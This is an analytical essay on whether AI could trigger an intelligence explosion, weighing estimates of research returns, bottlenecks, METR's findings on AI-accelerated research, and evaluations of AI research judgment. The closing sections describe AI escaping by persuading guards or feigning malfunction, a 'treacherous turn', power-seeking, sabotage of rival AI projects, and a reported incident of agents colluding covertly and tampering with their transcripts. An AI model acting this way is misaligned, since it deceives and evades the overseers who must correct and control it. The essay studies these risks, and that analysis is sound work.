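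This doesn't carry over neatly to AI software. The eighteen-fold figure measures spending, which includes equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues note that *r* is lower if only labour increases. But the result still means that falling research productivity is not enough to refute runaway growth. More recently, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, a result the economics writer Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because *r* can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find.

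### The tenth that nobody can speed up

A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and a new tool does nine hours of the work instantly but doesn't speed up the last hour. The job is now ten times faster, and no improvement to the tool can raise that gain. In practice the gain would be smaller, since no tool is infinitely fast. If the tool does nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes only about five times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and thinks self-improving AI would very likely face at least one such bottleneck.

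The argument is sound, but a tenfold limit would still allow an explosion in the ordinary sense. Ord points out that AI research at ten times the human pace would deliver a decade of progress every year, with many of the dangers associated with runaway growth. The limit also depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. If that share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum gain rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. The bottleneck therefore offers much reassurance only if it is large and stays large as AI improves.

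### Physical limits

Thorstad's main example here is again chips. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes them overheat, and each new factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to run into similar obstacles.

Nobody seriously disputes that growth has a limit, but most recent work on intelligence explosions is about software, which can keep improving on the chips that companies already have. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that better software could increase effective computing power by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. By comparison, the number of transistors on the best chips grew by seven and a half orders of magnitude between 1972 and 2022. Forethought's estimate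 is speculative because it concerns algorithms that nobody has invented.

Thorstad suggests that software may also be close to its limits, since researchers have been working on neural networks and search algorithms for decades. Progress since then counts against this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

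### Intelligence and computing power

The last of the five reasons is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, its exponential growth would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. Thorstad adds that if intelligence had kept pace with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and few people believe they did.

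Ord answers that progress often looks linear because of the scale chosen. Strength in chess and Go is usually measured by Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about ten every decade. Both descriptions are equally accurate, so the chess data cannot show whether progress is linear or exponential.

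This removes a piece of evidence against the singularity hypothesis but doesn't support it. Weather forecasts aren't measured on a logarithmic scale, and Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence should say on what scale. The economic models avoid the problem by counting AI researchers instead of measuring their intelligence.

But this leaves out the quality of the researchers. Chan and colleagues concede that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore uses two quantities where most models use one. The first is how much better technology increases the research that AI does with a given amount of computing power. The second is how quickly better technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

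### Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single early observation, and he thinks it confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The example also doesn't get past the first step, since it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. This is a good objection to the example, but Chalmers's proportionality thesis could still be true.

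Thorstad divides Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy improvement into three groups. One group is plausible but modest, such as giving a machine more text or more hardware, or tidying up a simulated brain. These changes would help for a while, but Bostrom gives no reason to think they would make a machine superintelligent. Reasons in another group, such as the idea that one clever insight might be all that is missing, amount to restating the hope that an explosion will happen.

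The third group of reasons concerns history. Bostrom argues for falling recalcitrance (difficulty of improvement) on the assumption that roughly constant effort kept doubling computing capacity. Thorstad replies that this effort grew eighteen-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

For chips, that conclusion holds only if improvement means a percentage gain, but Bostrom's equation uses absolute gains. Between 1971 and 2014, capacity grew about three-million-fold at a steady percentage rate, so the amount added each year also grew about three-million-fold. Eighteen times the effort produced three million times the improvement, which means recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If the designers' abilities had grown in step with the chips, his equation would still give singular growth, with an exponent *p* of about 1.8. The correction to the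 history therefore does little by itself to weaken the case for singular growth. Thorstad's stronger point is that capacity is not intelligence, and a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as good at designing chips.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The most useful estimates for AI itself come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research effort, measured by the number of published papers, with the improvement of software in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. They measured improvement using existing estimates of how quickly better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Their central estimates of *r* are between 1.2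 and 1.9.

The uncertainty is large. In two of the fields, the 90% credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. The whole interval is above 1 only for language models, at 1.07 to 3.21. The number of papers is also a rough measure of effort. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves out the work behind that technique. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

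A different problem probably makes the estimates too high. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, and some improvements only help much at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, whose advantage over older designs is much greater in large training runs than in small ones. If computing power had not grown, the same researchers might have achieved less. However, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools, which would tend to make them too low.

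Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if these values held after full automation. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is about the current pace, the first nine take about 17 months. By then software is improving more than ten times as fast as it is now.

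One odd input is the λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers produce more than twice as much, even though they duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. Even if it is, the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same ratio, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, although the arrival of millions of AI researchers would presumably cause an immediate jump. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats this initial speed-up as a separate quantity.

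More seriously, the calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data. Ho and Whitfill tried including computing power in research effort, using figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, which puts *r* just under 1.

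The two-thirds weight has a larger consequence for an explosion that comes from software alone, in which the number of AI researchers grows rapidly but the number of chips stays the same. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, doubling the researchers increases effort by only about 26%, and the effective *r* is a third of the original figure.

| How effort is measured | *r* if researchers are all that matters | *r* with fixed computing power at two-thirds weight |
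|---|---|---|
| Papers, lowest central estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Papers, highest central estimate | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.95 | 0.3 |

Every value in the last column is below 1, so the loop would fade. The same data can therefore be consistent with either a tenfold acceleration in a year and a half or no lasting acceleration, depending on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips.

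### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers use computing power to test ideas as well as to train finished models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labor and computing power, which measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for fixed computing power, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, fixed computing power limits research effort however many researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if new ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

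The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible.

But perhaps researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because ideas that work on a small model often fail on a big one. As the largest models grew, experiments of that size became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, as a company does when it cannot do without something. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is about −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking without more experiments produces no progress. More efficient software would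 not help either, since it makes the experiments and the largest models cheaper in the same proportion.

Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the computing used for training. In the second version, this assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which they admit could make the estimate badly wrong. The first version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis reversed its result, which should have changed little if that version were correct.

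The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what works in a huge model from tests on small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already do this to some extent, and that further research might improve their predictions. Ho and Whitfill suggest a direct test, in which a company would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare what they discover.

A shortage of computing power could also rule out runaway growth but still allow a very large acceleration. Tom Davidson of Forethought gives an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* If σ is about 0.83, just below the threshold of 1, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most a factor of about 30, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about twelve days.

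### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

Training data could run short before chips do. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can produce its own training material because a computer can check the answers. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), the news site Transformer describes how a model makes up a large number of problems and its developers train the next model on the solutions that pass the check. AI research is fairly well suited to this method, since an AI can change a training program and measure whether the result is better. Biology is much less so, because laboratory feedback is slow and expensive. If data runs short, recursive self-improvement may therefore continue but produce systems that become extremely good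 at building AI and improve slowly at much else.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, such as deciding which problem is worth working on. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, models AI improving both hardware and software, with progress in each helping the other. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, this could in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks still need people, if automation spreads fast enough through both kinds of research. There is little evidence about which tasks will still need people, or how quickly their number will shrink.

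A huge research workforce could also run out of work that can be done in parallel. In the standard growth model, adding researchers always speeds up progress, without limit. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast from the first day. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell, in *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026), develops a model in which the current state of the software limits how much extra researchers can add at once, so a sudden increase in their number cannot cause a sudden jump in progress. His model is more realistic but harder to fit to data. It also casts doubt on using the standard model for explosive growth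 at all, since economists tested that model on growth of a few per cent a year.

Training is also slow, since a large run can take three months or more. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a company that relied entirely on three-month runs would need each one to deliver two and a half years of progress at today's pace. It could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training. Better algorithms also reduce the time needed to reach a given level of capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that keep making their successors faster to train, although not indefinitely. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much training time would slow an explosion.

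### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of *r* apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, better AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which produce better AI. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can stop it.

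One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, to measure AI capability. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The estimated gain has been about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. This figure is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The gain per point would have to be about 1.7 times as large to reach the threshold, and it appears to be growing.

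These numbers are rough. In *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note from METR, which tests what AI models can do, Parker Whitfill and a co-author call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also helped to produce the estimates of *r* and the study of experiments, so the three results are less independent than they look. Ord adds that measurements this noisy are least useful close to the threshold.

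The futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop is much further from the threshold. In a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog, he calculated that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He based this on evidence of how much research AI can do alone. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At an 80% success rate, they could handle research tasks of only about 15 minutes, while a METR test had put a leading model at three hours on programming tasks. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are different, but thinks the gap is too large for this difference to explain fully.

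This helps explain why he is so much more pessimistic about the loop than Cunningham and colleagues. Their estimate starts from how much more productive AI makes engineers, and an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save an engineer a lot of time. Productivity is the better measure for acceleration while people remain in charge, but AI's ability to work independently matters more for full automation. Engineers may, however, overestimate how much AI helps them.

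Naam also disagrees with Chan and colleagues about what would follow full automation. They estimate *r* from the history of AI software and find it is above 1, while he expects diminishing returns to dominate unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He argues that accelerating progress would require exponentially more chips and money, which their calculation leaves out. In September he saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up, but in November METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI.

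## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Most figures that AI companies publish about their own research measure how much of the work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts it at over 90% by November. Anthropic also tracks the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

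OpenAI measures effort instead. Pistillo and colleagues note that in November 2026, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labour. All of these numbers have risen quickly or are already high, but none measures how much faster research is going.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed

Suppose a team of programmers used to write 100 lines of code a day. If AI takes over 80 of those lines, AI writes 80% of the code and the team produces as much as before. If the programmers still write their 100 lines and AI adds 400, AI again writes 80% of the code, but the team produces five times as much.

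In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. One reason for caution is that when a tool makes work faster, people use it for less important tasks. A survey report by METR (2026) therefore distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value. For example, a researcher who can make charts ten times faster may make a lot of charts that were not worth making before.

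The 26% figure has a similar problem. If AI now instantly does work that used to take 26% of people's time, the rest still takes 74% as long as the whole job did, so research goes at most about 35% faster. The gain is smaller if people have to check the AI's work, or if the AI mostly leads less important projects. AI's help with the other 74% comes on top of this and could easily matter more, since a company could double its pace even if AI never led a project.

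Handing more work to AI could also bring larger gains as people become the slowest part of the process. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that its model Claude spends around 80% of session time waiting for human input.

Staff give much larger estimates when asked directly. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing,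 and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on better evidence. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and test results, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

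METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models grew before and after October 2025. Growth since then has been 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Because test scores are an imperfect guide to ability, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

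METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October.

METR is confident that computing power for training did not start growing faster, which would have been the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. Its best guess, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from using AI in research, though it calls this number very uncertain. Taken literally, the estimate implies that progress without AI help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and that AI help multiplies that pace by about 1.7. Staff told METR that most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, and little so far from research it does alone.

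The evidence that AI progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that AI caused the speedup. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. A new training method, for instance, can raise scores faster even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Their scores jumped when they first appeared and have since risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. AI may have helped develop new training methods, but the trend alone doesn't show how much it helped.

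METR also gives reasons why even the doubling could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speedup. But the estimate describes the recent past, so it may soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help others go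 faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its estimate is the best available, but it covers only one company and readers have to take much of it on trust.

A doubled pace is also far from an intelligence explosion. If AI makes research twice as fast and then stays equally useful, progress continues at that higher speed. An explosion would require each gain in speed to lead to further large gains. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the assessment and is not confident.

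### Can AI decide what to try next?

How far recursive self-improvement can go depends partly on AI's research judgment, because a system that writes excellent code for the wrong experiment wastes computing power. Two tests from 2026 give very different impressions of how good that judgment is.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure judgment separately from programming skill. The tested model receives a research problem and describes experiments to run. A second AI system, which is the same in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiments and reports the results. The first model then decides what to do next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on a single high-end chip. In a sample problem, the model must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, full of spam and cookie notices. The goal is for a small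 model trained on the selection to predict clean text as well as possible.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts attempt the eight tasks, at least two on each, with the same chip time and AI programmer. They compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

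This advantage has also grown very quickly. The efficiency with which the leading models reach good solutions doubled every three months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the best solutions they eventually find doubled only about every 15 months throughout the period. The effect on the growth of AI capability depends heavily on whether research mostly needs faster ways to reach good results or better results than anyone has found.

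The models had some weaknesses that their scores don't reflect. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the scientific literature. The human experts' solutions had none either. The tasks may reward skilful combination of known methods, in which case they can't show whether AI can invent new ones.

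All eight tasks also have a clear score to improve, whereas in real research people often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The drop could be due to chance with so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt this harder version. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the 2.3 would hold in a laboratory.

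The "shadow evaluations" that Kapoor and colleagues published in August 2026, mentioned earlier, had no such score. Researchers with unpublished papers judged AI agents' attempts at the same questions. They rejected the attempts, in which the agents kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

This is much closer to real research than improving a score on one chip. But the agents ran on an earlier model, and such results become outdated quickly. The authors had also already settled on their own answers, which may have made them judge the agents' work more harshly. And the study provides little evidence of how much AI speeds up research today, since an agent that cannot produce an acceptable paper alone might still save a scientist weeks of work.

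A third test suggests that AI is weaker on questions that only judgment can settle. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Because the test scores models against expert opinion, a model could lose points for preferring a proposal that would have worked better.

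These results are compatible, because by late 2026 AI could be better than experts at finding an efficient route to a measurable goal and still be poor at telling worthwhile ideas from hopeless ones. Neither TasteVal nor the shadow evaluations tested whether AI can choose a good problem, because in both cases people had already chosen it.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Of 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. The 25 researchers agreed more about the danger than about the outcome. They broadly expected AI agents to get better at coding and mathematics, and to change gradually from assistants into autonomous developers.

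They disagreed about what would happen after that. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see the newest models first, but they also work among people who are betting on rapid progress, so it isn't clear which group's judgment is more reliable. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured. A person can also call something a severe risk and think it unlikely, so 20 out of 25 isn't a probability.

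The forecasts with the shortest timelines mostly extend recent trends. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. A trend fitted to a few months of one company's data is weak support for a date, especially if the company handed over the easiest work first.

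The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model in which improvements in research judgment have a large effect. Under the assumptions its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, the median date for superintelligence is mid-2030, and there is a 46% chance that it arrives before 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his assumption about research judgment with their own faster trend. This moved the median to late 2028 and raised the chance of superintelligence before 2030 to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend continues, that it holds for experiments on a far larger scale, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments. They measured only the ability to choose experiments.

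Others, such as Naam, expect diminishing returns to prevail, but some cautious forecasts already look too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate is well above that, though 1.3 is still at the edge of its plausible range. The estimate is evidence against the view that AI tools would make little difference to the pace of research, but much weaker evidence that the pace will keep rising.

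### Why early data may not settle the argument

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together researchers, policy experts and forecasters who disagreed about how far automation would go. Some expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, while others expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) concluded that new data might not settle the dispute, because the two sides interpret data using different assumptions about how research works. An intelligence explosion could therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

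In a hypothetical example, AI does its share of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. One group expects AI's share to level off because the remaining tasks need human judgment. Another expects AI to take over those tasks too, as it did the earlier ones.

| | AI's share if it levels off | Speed of research | AI's share if it keeps rising | Speed of research |
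|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20% | 1.25× | 20% | 1.25× |
| This year | 50% | 2× | 50% | 2× |
| Next year | 60% | 2.5× | 75% | 4× |
| The year after | 65% | 2.9× | 95% | 20× |

The figures are identical up to this year, so even careful measurement could not tell the two groups apart. Most of the acceleration on the right comes at the end, when AI takes over the last tasks holding back the rest. The example leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and a possible shortage of chips, which could keep progress slow even with full automation.

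METR's doubling fits both halves of the table. The share of code that AI writes is even less useful as evidence, since someone who thinks good ideas are the bottleneck can expect it to reach 100% without speeding up research much. Better evidence would come from the tasks that people still do, such as deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. If AI became good at those tasks and research sped up only a little, that would be strong evidence against an explosion. The case for levelling off would be much stronger if AI stayed bad at them for several years while the rest of the work was automated.

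Even useful evidence may reach people outside the companies too late. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the company uses the resulting systems. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument untenable, but outsiders know their scores only because Anthropic invited METR in. Of the 25 researchers in the 2025 interviews, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems most capable of AI research for their own use.

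## What an explosion adds to the argument for catastrophe

Fast progress in AI is not in itself a disaster. The best-known argument that leads from an explosion to a catastrophe comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In Thorstad's summary, it comes to roughly this:

1. Self-improving AI becomes superintelligent within days, months or at most a few years.
2. The first system to get there gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.
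3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a superintelligence need not care about people.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power and survival (instrumental convergence).
5. So unless people take effective steps to prevent it, the superintelligence may well cause an existential catastrophe.

The main objection to rapid superintelligence is that harder problems and scarce chips would slow progress. The usual reply is that the number of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty of their work, but the available estimates don't resolve the disagreement.

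One objection to the claim about a decisive advantage is that intelligence is not power. A brilliant program in a data centre has no army, and its makers can restrict what it connects to. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, add that other AI systems might keep it in check. Bostrom replies that a superintelligence could persuade its guards to release it, or pretend to malfunction so that they temporarily lift the restrictions. It might not need to escape. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that owners may hand over control because it is profitable. An AI that officially only gives advice could end up running a company if its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

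### What a superintelligence would aim for

The orthogonality thesis comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Under the thesis, a system could have enormous skill of this kind and still care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

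Some critics expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to recognise what is right and act on it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds would come to share one set of values, centred on things like joy, growth and choice. Bostrom answers that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever else it takes to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans his life normally but doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and who may be irrational without being unintelligent. Goertzel concedes that universal values would probably be abstract enough to include many that people today would find abhorrent.

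A more serious limitation is that the thesis only concerns what is possible. Concluding that a superintelligence would probably have harmful goals also requires the claim that good goals are hard to instil. Bostrom thinks they are, since it is easier to build an AI that calculates digits of pi than one with human values. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) contrasts this with Goertzel's view that AI is increasingly good at learning complicated things, and that human values may be only somewhat harder to learn than the rest. Language models have since supported Goertzel's view by showing that AI can learn to describe human values very well, but a system can know what people value without pursuing it.

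Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to count grains of sand can't do so if people switch it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival. Money, computing power and influence would also help it. Keeping its present goal would help too, because a future version with a different goal would stop counting. Bostrom considers keeping the same goals even more basic than survival for software, which can move between machines or copy itself.

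This reasoning applies best to goals that extend into the future, and many tasks are small and soon finished, but even a small task could cause trouble. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes a powerful AI that is told to clean the dust from one room and uses up a large share of the world's resources checking again and again that it hasn't missed a speck. The example assumes that the system tries to make success as certain as possible. A system that stops when the room is clean enough has much less reason to seek power, so the premise depends partly on how developers build their systems.

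The conclusion includes the words "unless people take effective steps", and the most natural step is to catch bad goals while the system is still weak. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thinks a weak AI would give itself away, because a web of lies is hard to maintain. Baum and colleagues call this a "sordid stumble" and considered it much more plausible in 2017, when AI was far from able to outwit people.

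The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to both views. Chan and colleagues report that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved were supposed to work in isolation, but coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. So systems far short of superintelligence have already tried to hide misbehaviour. People found out, but one failed cover-up is weak evidence that more capable systems would fail too.

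### The jobs an explosion does

In this argument, an explosion puts one system far ahead of its rivals, gives it abilities that people cannot match, leaves no time to learn from smaller failures, and lets one misaligned system shape its successors. An argument for catastrophe doesn't need an explosion if something else can produce these four effects, or if the argument doesn't depend on them.

Of the things an explosion would provide, a lead over rivals is the hardest to get without one. If AI capability doubles every 18 months, a company six months ahead of its rival has a system about 26% more capable. If capability doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times as capable. Thorstad argues that if powerful AI emerges more slowly, other projects have time to compete, so it is less clear how one system could come to dominate.

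A lead could still build up gradually. Sotala imagines Google growing steadily more powerful by following an AI adviser's advice, while code the adviser wrote quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. And a disaster may not need a single winner. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to threaten a global disaster with ten million or more deaths. In one of his scenarios, several escaped AI systems each attack early, despite poor odds, because a more capable rival might otherwise act first. They do enormous damage before people contain them. An explosion therefore matters more to the argument that one AI could take over the world than to the argument that AI could kill millions of people.

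Decades of ordinary research could produce abilities that people cannot match. A takeover might also require only a few of them, such as skill at manipulation, hacking or biological warfare, which Sotala calls crucial capabilities. The level of skill that is dangerous depends on the defences against it. He adds that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe relies on similar abilities and resources, including hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad thinks this argument and others give too little detail.

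Slower progress should give people more chances to learn from failures. But an AI that hides its goals until it can win gives few useful warnings, however fast progress is. People may also see the warnings and carry on. In the gradual takeover Sotala describes, companies and governments hand one function after another to AI. They know this is risky, but they continue because the systems are profitable and too much depends on them to stop. So a lack of time is only one of several reasons people might fail to correct a problem.

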